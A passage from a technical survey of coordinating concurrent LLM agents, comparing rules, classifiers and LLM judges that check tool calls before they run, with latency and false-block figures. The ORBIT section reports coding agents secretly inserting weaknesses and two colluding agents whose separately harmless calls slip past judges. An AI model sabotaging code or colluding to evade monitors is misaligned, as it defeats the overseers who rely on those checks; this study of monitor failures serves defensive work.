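Compensation stopped the message only when the developer's check blocked the work in advance. In the other four cases, the message had already been sent and no later step could recall it. Restoring a saved state also led to repeated messages, because the second run sent them again after tool failures and timeouts.

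Atomix sent no invalid messages, and it did not achieve this by blocking everything, since every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid cases. Two older methods also sent no invalid messages, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of custom code per tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix. With 500 trials, Atomix's true rate of invalid messages could still be as high as 0.74%. The result also depends on the adapter labelling the message as irreversible.

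Holding a call also has limits. The agent receives a receipt instead of a result, so it can't quote a payment reference that doesn't exist yet. If one transaction contains both a payment and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other, so the email can fail permanently after the payment has gone through. Atomix can then only record what happened.

### CoAgent's notification protocol

Lyu and colleagues instead let calls run by default and inform the agents they affect. A database transaction can't determine whether a change matters to it, so the database has to delay or discard the transaction. A language model can often determine this and repair only the part of its work that depended on the old value. In the canary example, agent B would need to correct only the image of its new deployment.

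Notifying every agent of every change can trigger an endless series of updates. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while another sets *y* to half of *x*. If both values start at 8, each agent reads 8 and writes 4. Each is then notified that the other value is now 4 and writes 2. The next notification leads each to write 1, and so on. If the agents ran one after the other, the values would end at 4 and 2.

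CoAgent avoids this by deciding the order in advance:

1. **Fix the order.** Each agent gets a rank at launch. The final result has to match a run in which the agents work one at a time in order of rank.
2. **Filter reads.** An agent sees its own changes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked agents, even if they have already taken effect. For files, CoAgent keeps earlier copies. For a list of running programs, which it can't copy, it stores the result of the query after each change. For an arbitrary database query, it first undoes the higher-ranked changes and then lets the agents that made them decide whether to try again.
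3. **Register an inverse, then write.** Before each change, the tool saves whatever it would need to reverse it, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. The change then takes effect immediately.
4. **Reorder late writes.** If a lower-ranked agent writes after a higher-ranked one, CoAgent undoes the higher-ranked changes and applies the late one in its proper place. If the higher-ranked agent had simply overwritten the value, CoAgent only records the late write, because the overwrite would have erased it anyway.
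5. **Notify in one direction.** When an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, the higher-ranked agent receives the new value before its next model step. It can then keep, revise or withdraw its own actions. CoAgent reopens agents that had finished if a notice arrives for them.
6. **Hold changes that have no inverse.** An email or payment waits until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

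In the halving example, the first-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and never gets a notification about *y*. The second agent, which had set *y* to 4, is notified that *x* is now 4, changes *y* to 2 and stops.

The ranks also determine which agent has to wait. If the agent cancelling the retail order ranks first, its refund can go out at once, and the other agent has to withdraw its address change. If the agent changing the address ranks first, CoAgent has to hold the refund until that agent has finished with its customer. CoAgent assigns the ranks before anyone knows which agents will conflict, so it can't choose the less disruptive ranking.

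### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the final result is serializable in order of rank. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from a suitable starting state.
- Each agent acts only through registered tools with correct footprints, and takes in every notice before its next action.
- An agent that receives a notice judges correctly whether the change matters, and revises exactly those actions that depended on the old value.

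The proof compares the real run with an ideal one in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in the order and every read returns the right value. Both runs end in the same state because CoAgent undoes and reorders writes that arrive late, and an agent that repairs its work after a notice ends up where it would have been if it had first read the right value. In the ideal run, every arrow in the precedence graph points from a lower rank to a higher one, so the arrows can't form a cycle.

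In the canary example, if agent A, which repairs the cluster, ranks first, then A was right to leave out the canary, which did not exist yet in that order. The only fault is that B read geo's image before A repaired it. When B corrects the image, the result is the same as if B had read it after the repair.

The third assumption is the weak point, because code can enforce ranks, inverses and footprints but can't ensure that a language model judges correctly. Khan's verified programs don't depend on an agent's judgement in this way, but they achieve their guarantee by discarding work.

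### Ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested the protocol on five office tasks from WorkBench, a simulated workplace, and five repair tasks from AIOpsLab. The tasks in these benchmarks never compete for the same thing, so they wrote a second, conflicting task for each one. They also wrote rules for detecting when the final state differed from what running the two agents one after the other, in either order, would produce. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. Each of the five controls ran ten times on each of the ten workloads, for 100 trials per control.

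| Control | Correct results | Speed (one at a time = 1) | Token cost (one at a time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | The reference | 1 | 1 |
| None | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Two-phase locking | Far above 13% | 1.04 | Well above 1 |
| Optimistic control with a full restart | Far above 13% | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | About 5% below the reference | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Even with no concurrency control, running two agents at once was only about 1.5 times as fast as running them one at a time, because each pair had to wait for its slower agent. CoAgent kept most of that speedup.

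Locking lost nearly all of the speedup from running agents in parallel. The agents read widely before making changes, which led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Each time, the monitor had to undo one agent's work, clear its context and restart it. Optimistic control aborted agents an average of 0.95 times per trial and was slower than running the agents one at a time. On the worst workload, it used 2.33 times as many tokens as the reference.

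In all five of CoAgent's extra failures, the agent received the notice but wrongly decided it didn't matter. With only 100 trials, the true rate of such failures could be from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes.

The rate may depend more on what the agent must do to comply with the notice. In the canary example, acting on the notice helps B do its own task properly. The agents in *ClashBench* had to choose between their own task and someone else's, and those that recognised the conflict still interfered in 68.5% of runs. An agent told to give up the room it was asked to book might misjudge much more often than 5 times in 100.

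### The canary, timed

Lyu and colleagues also timed the canary workload under each control.

| Control | Total time | Final state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 s | Canary on the bad image | Neither agent noticed |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | B changed one field |
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Correct | No overlap |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Correct | The agents deadlocked at about 16 s, and B started again |
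| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | B discarded about 32 s of work |

Under CoAgent, A's repair of geo took effect at 15.7 seconds, and B received a notice with the new image. B read geo again, decided that only the canary's image was wrong and corrected it with one command. This completed the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change, whereas optimistic control took about 29 seconds to abort and redo the work. CoAgent used 1.2 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time.

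Optimistic control was slow here partly because B began by auditing the whole cluster. So all three of A's repairs changed something B had read, although only the repair to geo mattered. B couldn't tell from the abort which value was out of date, so it repeated everything.

The canary stayed on the bad image for those 6.4 seconds, which did no harm because it was running zero copies. If it had been serving customers, they would have reached the faulty version before B corrected it. A monitor that refused or delayed the call could have prevented that. Notification suits changes that can safely be wrong for a few seconds.

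### Separate working copies

Another approach is to isolate agents so that their changes can't conflict until they finish. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested this with a system called CAID. A manager agent maps the dependencies between parts of a program and assigns the parts to engineer agents. Each engineer edits and tests its own copy of the code, called a *worktree* in Git, then submits its changes for the manager to merge into the main version. If the merge fails, the engineer fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and resubmits.

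Geng and Neubig compared this with agents that shared one workspace and were told to stay out of each other's files. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the code of a research paper, and Commit0-Lite, where they fill in missing parts of Python libraries.

| Arrangement | PaperBench | Commit0-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Shared workspace with instructions | 55.5% | 56.1% |
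| Separate working copies | 63.3% | 59.1% |

The gap between the two team arrangements was wider on PaperBench, where the agents have no existing file structure to divide between them. On Commit0-Lite, four engineer agents working in separate copies took 1,583 seconds, compared with 693 for a single agent, and cost more than four times as much, partly because the manager merges changes one at a time. Going from four engineers to eight lowered the score.

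These figures show that separate copies work better than asking agents to be careful, but not that they work better than a monitor, because neither team had one. The STORM experiments made that comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STORM's check on every write beat separate copies by 18.7 points on Commit0-Lite, but by only 1.4 points on PaperBench (74.1% against 72.7%). Liu and colleagues also grouped the Commit0-Lite projects by how strongly their files depend on one another. In the most interdependent group, STORM scored 70.9%, a single agent 59.5% and separate copies 36.3%. That grouping is partly circular, since it takes into account how often the manager rejected work during the runs.

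The jinja project suggests that the write check was not the only cause, because the difference there came from better planning. The agents with separate copies discovered only at the merge that their changes to a shared file clashed. In the STORM run, the manager had seen the connection beforehand and given the linked files to one agent, so that group of tasks needed no rejections.

The two teams also got opposite results for separate copies. On Commit0-Lite, Geng and Neubig found that separate copies scored 3 points higher than instructions alone, while Liu and colleagues, who ran the same method with a different model, found that they scored 1.6 points lower.

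Separate copies also delay conflict detection until the merge. Git compares lines of text, so it reports two edits to the same line but not a renamed function that another agent still calls by its old name. Tests may catch that error. In the canary example, a merge would report no conflict because the two agents changed different things. Lyu and colleagues compare the protection from forking and merging to "read committed", one of the weaker isolation levels in databases.

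Many resources can't be copied, including the live clusters, production databases and outside services that Lyu and colleagues name. An agent can copy a calendar, but two agents with separate copies could each book the same room for ten o'clock, and someone would have to cancel one meeting when the copies were merged. Geng and Neubig acknowledge that software is unusually well suited to their method because it has clear file boundaries, version control and automatic tests.

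An organisation could use both approaches. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes isolating agents according to how their work is related. Agents with unrelated tasks would each get exclusive resources, agents building one product would work on separate branches, and agents trying rival solutions would each get a sealed environment. A monitor would still have to cover any live resources the agents share.

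### Why the results on optimistic validation differ

Optimistic validation prevented every violation with no waiting in Atomix's contention test, but in CoAgent's test it was slower than running the agents one after the other. These results are compatible because the amount of work lost to a rejection was very different in the two tests.

| | Atomix's test | CoAgent's test |
|---|---|---|
| Work between read and write | A short pause or one call to GPT-4o-mini, about 0.7 s | Many model steps over tens of seconds |
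| What the agents read | One order | Often the whole cluster |
| What a rejected agent repeats | One round of reading, planning and writing | Its entire task |
| How the test measures cost | Waiting time and rejections | Total time and tokens |

The length of each attempt alone accounts for much of the difference. Suppose peers write to a resource every 30 seconds on average. By the earlier formula, an agent that needs 0.7 seconds between reading and writing makes 1.02 attempts on average, while one that needs 32 seconds makes 2.9. Each of the slower agent's attempts also takes about 45 times as long. Reading a whole cluster raises the number of attempts further.

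Optimistic validation never makes an agent wait, so a test that measures waiting will always score it zero, however much work the agents repeat. In Atomix's test with four GPT-4o-mini agents, three rejections led to about two seconds of repeated planning. In the canary run, a single abort discarded 32 seconds of work.

Optimistic validation can still work for long tasks, as in STORM. STORM rejects only the outdated write, so the agent keeps its context and continues from there, whereas the optimistic control in CoAgent's test restarts the agent. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between a bare "retry" and a detailed account of the conflict, since the details help the agent adapt but require a model that can use them.

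CoAgent's experiment therefore omits its most relevant competitor, a monitor that refuses a call and explains why. Nobody has compared this kind of refusal with notification on the same tasks. In the canary example, such a monitor would refuse A's repair because the list of deployments had changed since A read it. A would then list the deployments again and see the canary. If A repaired it along with the others, the result would be correct, with no bad image left and only one extra step. But when A saw the canary at the end of the recorded run, it decided that the canary was not part of the incident. Refusing a call can ensure that an agent has current information, but not that the agent interprets it correctly.

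The existing comparisons also come from each system's own designers. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods and forced the agents to overlap. Lyu and colleagues did the same with ten hand-built pairs of tasks, never with more than two agents in conflict. With ten agents, a late write from the lowest-ranked one could require CoAgent to undo the work of several others and notify them all. No experiment has measured how often that would happen or how long the repairs would take.

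## Tests of rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges, and the delay each adds

Before refusing or holding a call, a monitor has to decide whether an overlap would do harm, and the agent waits while it decides. A rule that compares footprints takes well under a millisecond, and a classifier, a small trained model that scores each call, can be as fast. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a call should run, takes a second or more, but it can assess what each agent is trying to do.

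### Two functions in one file

Suppose the file `billing.py` has a function called `tax_rate`, which returns 0.2 for a tax of 20%, and another called `invoice_total`, which adds up what a customer owes. Agent A is changing `tax_rate` to return 20 instead. Agent B, which read the file before A's change, now sends an edit to `invoice_total`. If B's edit adds a delivery charge, the two changes are compatible. If B's edit multiplies the price by `tax_rate`, a customer who spends $50 will owe $1,000 in tax.

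| Method | What it takes in | What it decides here | What it needs to know about peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule comparing files | The footprints of both calls | Stop B, whatever B's edit contains | Which files peers are changing, and the current versions |
| Rule comparing functions | The same, in smaller units | Let B through, unless B's footprint includes the functions its new code uses | Which functions peers are changing |
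| Classifier | Numbers describing the pair, such as the distance between the edits, the age of B's read and whether one edit names the other function | Stop B if the score is above a threshold | The peer's call, and many past pairs labelled harmful or harmless |
| LLM judge | The text of both edits and both agents' goals | Stop B if it notices that the edits use different units | The peer's edit and goal |

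A rule with complete footprints would get both versions of B's edit right, because only the tax version uses the function A is changing. The judge could get them right without complete footprints, and it could also tell B what was wrong. But an agent's goal isn't in its tool calls, so the software running the agents has to give the judge each agent's task. If A is still planning, the judge has no edit to read, only a goal such as "store tax rates as percentages".

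Merging the text automatically would not reveal the problem. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system that merges agents' simultaneous edits character by character and always keeps both. The system cannot detect duplicate declarations, mismatched types or broken references, so a separate agent looks for them with the programming language's error checks. Those checks would find nothing wrong in `billing.py`, since 0.2 and 20 are both valid numbers. Based on 60 inspected runs, *CodeCRDT* estimates that 5–10% of runs contain conflicts of meaning. It also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5–10%, so the estimate is unreliable.

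### Direct tests on conflicts

Two papers from 2026 test these methods on conflicts over shared resources. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule on 60 new scenarios modelled on the five conflict types in *ClashBench*. In these conflicts, an agent needs something that a running task already holds. Each scenario also has a version without a conflict, to check whether the rule blocks calls unnecessarily.

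LeaseGuard keeps a *lease* for each protected resource, a reservation that records the owner, the expiry time, a test of whether the owner's task is still healthy, and whether others can share the resource. When a call arrives, LeaseGuard converts the resource's name to its canonical form, finds the lease, repeats the health test and classifies the call's effect. It lets harmless calls through and limits those that would only slow the owner down. It refuses destructive calls unless they have specific permission to displace the owner. When it refuses a call, it offers an alternative where it can, such as a different port or a temporary folder.

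The table combines the results for two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, with 120 conflict runs per method.

| Method | Running task destroyed | New task done with the running task intact |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to preserve other work | 73.3% | 21.7% |
| List of forbidden operations | 0% | 10.8% |
| Lock that admits one request at a time | 87.5% | 10.8% |
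| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

The lock made no difference because it controlled when a destructive call ran but didn't check whether the agent had the right to make it. The list of forbidden operations protected running tasks by preventing most new ones. In scenarios without a conflict, agents under LeaseGuard completed 98.3% of their tasks, so it rarely interfered with their work.

LeaseGuard's decisions took 0.086 milliseconds on average, and 95% took less than 0.2 milliseconds. After a refusal, the agent needed another model call to choose an alternative. That call took about 1 second with Granite and 3.2 seconds with Qwen.

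With only 60 scenarios, the true rate of destroyed tasks could still be as high as 6%. The models also chose from a fixed list of actions, and every contested resource already had a lease, so the test left out the difficult work of finding footprints. LeaseGuard determines which agent may displace another, but it cannot detect whether two edits to `billing.py` are compatible.

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compares a rule, classifiers and an LLM on the same conflicts. The dataset has 715 pairs of pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) that coding agents had open at the same time. In 167 pairs, the version-control program Git could not merge the two automatically. The table shows how well each method separated these pairs from the others in repositories set aside for testing.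 The score, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a random conflicting pair above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rule: do the agents' own changes share a file? | 0.694 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, given both lists of changed files | 0.732 |
| Rule: do the full branch histories share a file? | 0.877 |
| Logistic model with 12 features | 0.882 |
| Random forest with the same features | 0.902 |

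Branch history matters because Git merges two branches by comparing each with the last version they have in common, so a branch can bring in older changes that its agent never made. In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the agents themselves had not changed any of the same files. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 92% of the conflicts where they had changed the same file, but only 2 of the other 79.

Because the classifiers had the history and the LLM didn't, this comparison doesn't show that classifiers are a better kind of method. A simple rule given the same history nearly matched the logistic model.

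The 167 cases are also not all collisions between agents. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild the agents' own changes from a common starting point for 48 of the 79, and all 48 merged cleanly. Some of those pull requests might have conflicted with the main version of the code even without the other agent. The label also covers only text conflicts. Git would normally merge two edits to separate parts of `billing.py` without reporting a conflict, so this test would count the tax error as clean.

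Trying the merge took a median of 0.02 seconds. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that when an exact check is this fast, a coordinator should run it on every pair instead of predicting the result. The same applies to a monitor that can look up a room's bookings or a disk's free space.

They also tested whether descriptions of the agents' tasks reveal conflicts in advance, which is close to what an LLM judge does when it reads other agents' goals. The task was to predict whether two pull requests would eventually change the same file, given their titles, descriptions and timing. An LLM scored 0.704, compared with 0.644 for matching words, and adding other information available at the time raised the LLM's score to 0.740. These scores are too low to justify blocking calls based on goals alone.

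Acting on weak predictions also causes long delays. In a simulation based on 97 repositories, a classifier with a score of 0.66 delayed work that seemed likely to overlap. In the median repository, this removed 92% of the overlaps but lengthened the schedule by 65%. Perfect predictions would have removed all the overlaps and lengthened the schedule by 33%, while handling pull requests one at a time would have lengthened it by 167%.

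Neither paper tests an LLM judge on live tool calls from agents with unfinished work. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that test whether a model can predict conflicts when given its peers' goals and activities, and whether it can detect conflicts from stale reads and failed writes.

### Tests on unsafe calls

Most tests of pre-execution checks concern calls that are unsafe or that the user didn't authorise, not collisions between agents. They show how fast different checks are and what information a check needs, but their accuracy figures may not hold for collisions.

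*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) compares a fast monitor with an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The monitor, also called NEXUS, checks an agent's planned tool calls using nine fixed rules, a scan of the arguments for things such as passwords, and a small classifier that scores nine features, including the number of steps and whether any step deletes something. It then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision.

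Both checked 200 plans that the team had written without using the vocabulary of the rules. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NEXUS scored 0.881, with a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 93.9%. GPT-4o scored 0.956. NEXUS took a median of 0.205 milliseconds per decision, and 99% of its decisions took less than half a millisecond. GPT-4o took about 1,200 milliseconds.

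F1 doesn't count the harmless calls that a monitor correctly allows, so it can be high even when false blocks are common. Of the 35 plans that NEXUS should have allowed, it blocked 3 and sent 13 to the user for confirmation. It therefore interrupted 46% of the harmless plans, which is far too many for a monitor that checks every call.

Two other NEXUS results are more relevant to collisions. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful and harmless tasks using the same tools, NEXUS had a precision of 50.8%, no better than chance with equal numbers of each. The harm depended on the user's intention, which the plan didn't contain. In a separate test, the harm came from a sequence of steps that were each acceptable alone. NEXUS caught none of the 95 harmful steps when it checked each turn separately. With a record of what the session had already accessed, it caught all 95 without needing a better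 classifier, and it stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions. Hossain and colleagues wrote those sessions themselves, so the perfect score shows only that their record contained the right information.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) tests a system that relies on rules alone. The system searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns associated with attacks, then applies the organisation's policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set built from known techniques, and wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by less than 23.1 milliseconds. The delay is about 40 times the NEXUS figure, but it includes sending the call to a separate server and receiving the answer.

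*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports an even lower false-block rate, 0.5%, for a check on errors in agents' tool use across 580 scenarios. But the check corrected only 19.9% of the failures, so a low false-block rate can mean that a check rarely intervenes.

### How much context a judge needs

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM judges with five different amounts of context. The judges reviewed tool calls from agents doing security testing, where the client allows attacks on some machines and forbids them on others. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 calls, of which 7.7% were out of scope. Each row of the table adds to the context in the row above, except the last, which replaces summaries with the full record.

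| What the judge received | GLM-5.2: precision | Recall | Cost per 1,000 calls | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision | Recall | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed call and a general policy | 0% | 0% | $0.79 | 40% | 0.5% | $3.01 |
| The user's request | 40% | 79% | $1.38 | 42% | 81% | $2.03 |
| The agent's earlier tool calls | 50% | 87% | $3.22 | 58% | 43% | $4.37 |
| Summaries of the tools' results | 51% | 86% | $4.81 | 59% | 40% | $7.51 |
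| The full record | 53% | 86% | $6.01 | 58% | 44% | $8.07 |

The judges missed nearly everything when they couldn't see the user's request, because whether a machine was off limits depended on what that client had said. To detect a collision, a judge would need to see the other agent's unfinished action.

Adding the agent's earlier calls to the input improved GLM-5.2 on both measures but nearly halved Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall. GLM-5.2's best F1 score was 0.66. Caldwell and colleagues also scored each human expert against the majority of the others, and the experts averaged 0.78. A judge for collisions would probably do best with the peers' relevant calls and goals rather than every agent's full history, because longer input costs more and any text in it can mislead the judge.

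*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on several agents at once. Coding agents worked on different problems in a shared copy of one repository, and some were secretly trying to insert a weakness into the code. One judge examined each action on its own, while another, called a guardian, also had the history of earlier actions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded: one compromised agent | Attacks that succeeded: two agents colluding |
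|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Judge without memory | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian with history | 12% | 34% |

Both judges stopped most attacks by a single agent but had no measurable effect on collusion. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluding agent's calls can look harmless separately. Conflicting calls can look harmless separately too, but they should be easier to detect because the agents aren't hiding anything. The guardian's result suggests that a long history isn't enough by itself. A table of reservations would show the judge which two calls to compare.

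The judge without memory wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. If a task had 30 checked calls, that would be a false-block rate of about 1.1% per call. The agents usually recovered by trying again, and their success rate didn't measurably change. Raising the threshold for blocking removed the false blocks, but the single compromised agent then succeeded in 30% of runs instead of 12%.

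### A two-stage classifier in use

Claude Code, one of the harnesses in *ClashBench*, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for it. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. It evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, only if its first answer is to block.

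| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but not misses, and it adds a miss each time it wrongly clears an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The sample was only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

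The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tools' results. Adding these made it worse at catching unauthorised actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Auto mode would not check either edit to `billing.py`. Changes to files inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. This is reasonable for one agent whose work a person will review, but B may build on A's change long before anyone reviews it. The default rules cover some conflicts, such as changing shared resources or stopping jobs that the agent didn't start. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier flagged commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs.

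Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Sending every uncertain overlap to a person would be slow and, given these results, probably not very accurate.

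Anthropic also gave the classifier current information about the repository. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a list of the changes that would be lost. This and other added context reduced its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. A monitor could similarly show a judge the current state of a resource, so the judge doesn't have to infer it from old messages.

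### A latency budget

The delay that a monitor adds to a call has four parts:

delay = interception + lookup + decision + waiting

A timeout limits how long the decision and the waiting can last.

| Part | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The call travels to the monitor and back | 8 ms with a separate server, as in AEGIS |
| Lookup | The monitor finds the relevant reservations and versions | Under 1 ms from memory, or about 1 s if it has to ask an outside service |
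| Decision | A rule, classifier or judge examines the call | 0.1–0.2 ms for a rule or small classifier, 1–3 s for a judge |
| Waiting | The call is held until a peer finishes | Zero to several minutes |
| Timeout | The monitor stops waiting and applies a default | A few seconds for a judge, 5 minutes for human review in AEGIS |

The 1–3 second delay for a judge comes from *MCAIR* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to check records of agents' work. Giving GPT-4o-mini the whole record instead of only the final answer raised its input from about 1,160 tokens to 4,960. *MCAIR* also tested a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity instead of its text. The probe took only 0.12–0.18 milliseconds, but it requires access to that activity, which providers of closed models don't normally allow.

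These delays matter less the longer an agent's step already takes. In *Held While Waiting*, a model call and a tool call together took about 5.2 seconds. Adding AEGIS's 8.3 milliseconds to each step would slow the agent by less than 0.2%, while a 1,200-millisecond judge on every call would slow it by 23%. If a call has to wait 30 seconds for another agent, using a judge instead of a rule adds little to the total time.

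### Using a judge only for uncertain calls

A *cascade* applies a fast check to every call and sends only the uncertain ones to a slower check. Suppose a rule takes 0.2 milliseconds and sends 5% of calls to a judge that takes 1,200. The average decision time is

0.2 + 0.05 × 1,200 = 60.2 ms

An average delay of 60 milliseconds per call would slow the average step by little more than 1%. But the delay is uneven: 95% of calls take 0.2 milliseconds to check, and the 5% that go to the LLM judge take 1.2 seconds. In a task with 50 calls, the chance that at least one goes to the judge is 92%, and the expected total delay is 3 seconds. An operator should therefore look at the slowest calls as well as the average.

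The 5% overlap rate can also change quickly. If an outage sends every agent to the same server, half of the calls might overlap, which would raise the average delay to 600 milliseconds and the judge's workload tenfold. Calls would then queue for the judge unless it could handle many at once.

Overall accuracy depends on both the rule and the judge. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calls would collide, and the rule sends 50 calls to the judge, including 19 of the 20. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of the colliding calls and 90% of the harmless ones it receives, it will block about 17 collisions and 3 harmless calls. Recall and precision would then both be 85%. Blocking every call the rule flagged would give 95% recall but only 38% precision.

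The rule should therefore flag too much rather than too little. In the billing example, a rule that compares whole files would send B's edit to the judge, which could let the delivery charge through and stop the tax calculation. Nobody has tested this kind of cascade on collisions, and the 90% in the example is invented. The nearest evidence from an LLM is CoAgent's experiment, where agents judged notices about their own plans and wrongly dismissed a notice in 5 of 100 trials.

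Some overlaps don't need an LLM judge. If agent A is cancelling an order and agent B tries to change its address, a rule can hold B's call immediately because the shop's policy already determines what to do.

### Reserving the resource while the judge decides

The monitor can't keep its table locked while a tool runs or a judge decides. But if it records nothing until the verdict, another agent can change the resource in the meantime.

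Suppose B's edit to `invoice_total` goes to the judge at 0 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, agent C sends its own edit to `invoice_total`. If the table has no reservation for B, the monitor lets C's edit run. At 1,200 milliseconds, the judge approves B's edit based on text that C has already replaced, and B overwrites C's work.

The monitor can prevent this by adding a provisional reservation for B before it calls the judge, then unlocking the table:

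```
atomically:
    answer = rule(call)
    if answer is not "uncertain":
        return answer              # reserving first if the call may run
    reserve(call, "pending", expiry = judge_limit + margin)
    seen = versions and peer actions given to the judge

verdict = judge(call, peers' calls and goals, judge_limit)

atomically:
    if verdict is "run" and seen is still current
            and the reservation is still valid:
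        change "pending" to "changing" and run the call
    else:
        release the reservation and return the reason
```

The reservation has to outlast both the judge's time limit and a slow tool call. Zhu and colleagues found that in LeaseGuard, a healthy task that failed to renew its lease in time lost its protection, and another agent could then destroy it. They recommend renewing leases reliably, or checking whether the owner is still working before reassigning the resource.

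Even with a reservation, the monitor needs to check again after the verdict. Agent A's action was already in progress when B's call arrived, so A may have finished, failed or changed its edit before the verdict. A person or script outside the monitor may also have changed the file. If outside changes arrive at random twice a minute on average, the chance of at least one is 3.9% during a 1.2-second judgement and 9.5% during a 3-second one. The second check only compares versions, so it takes a fraction of a millisecond.

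If something has changed, the verdict no longer applies. The monitor can run the rule again in case the overlap has disappeared, and otherwise send the new state back to the judge a limited number of times. B has to read the new version and reconsider its edit, because updating the version number in its record would not be enough. In one *S-Bus* experiment, software fetched the latest version of a document when certain words appeared in an agent's output, but didn't make the agent rewrite its work. The final result was as corrupted as with the check turned off.

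### When the judge doesn't answer in time

A judge can be slow, unavailable or return an answer the monitor can't interpret. The monitor must then either let the call through (*failing open*) or stop it (*failing closed*). LeaseGuard fails closed when it can't identify the resource or the operation. ORBIT makes this choice configurable for each defence.

The better choice depends on the effect of the call. Let *p* be the chance that an uncertain call would collide, H the time needed to repair the damage, and D the time lost by stopping the call. Letting it through is better when

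p × H < D

Suppose *p* is 10%. In the canary example, the affected agent corrected the damage 6.4 seconds after the change, so the expected repair time is 0.64 seconds. Stopping the call makes the agent repeat a step, which takes about 5.2 seconds. Failing open is better here, provided that the monitor tells the affected agent what happened and the system can tolerate a wrong state for a few seconds. If nobody can repair the damage, H has no limit and the monitor should stop the call.

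| Call | Default after a timeout |
|---|---|
| Read | Let it through and record the version |
| Change that the monitor can undo, on a resource that can be wrong for a few seconds | Let it through and notify the peers it affects |
| Change to a resource that customers or other live systems are using | Stop it and return the current state |
| Change that nobody can undo | Stop it and ask a person if the task is urgent |
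| Call with an unknown footprint or effect | Stop it |

The edit to `billing.py` belongs in the second row while the agents are still developing the code. If saving the file updates the live shop, the edit belongs in the third row.

An agent that receives a refusal may send the same call again, which adds to the load on a judge that is already too slow. Claude Code limits this by stopping the agent and asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the run.

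Timeouts also tend to cluster, because the judge is slowest when many calls overlap. A monitor that always failed open would therefore let through the most unchecked calls when collisions were most likely. Always failing closed could stop every agent during an outage the agents were supposed to repair. Setting the default by type of effect avoids both extremes, but the monitor has to store each tool's effect class in advance, because a judge that has timed out can't supply it.

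## Measuring precision and the cost of false blocks

To calculate a monitor's precision, a tester must know how many of the blocked calls would have done harm. None of those calls ran, so they left no results to inspect. For example, when a monitor blocks a change of address, the order looks the same afterwards whether the block prevented a wrong delivery or needlessly inconvenienced the customer.

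### What the blocked call would have done

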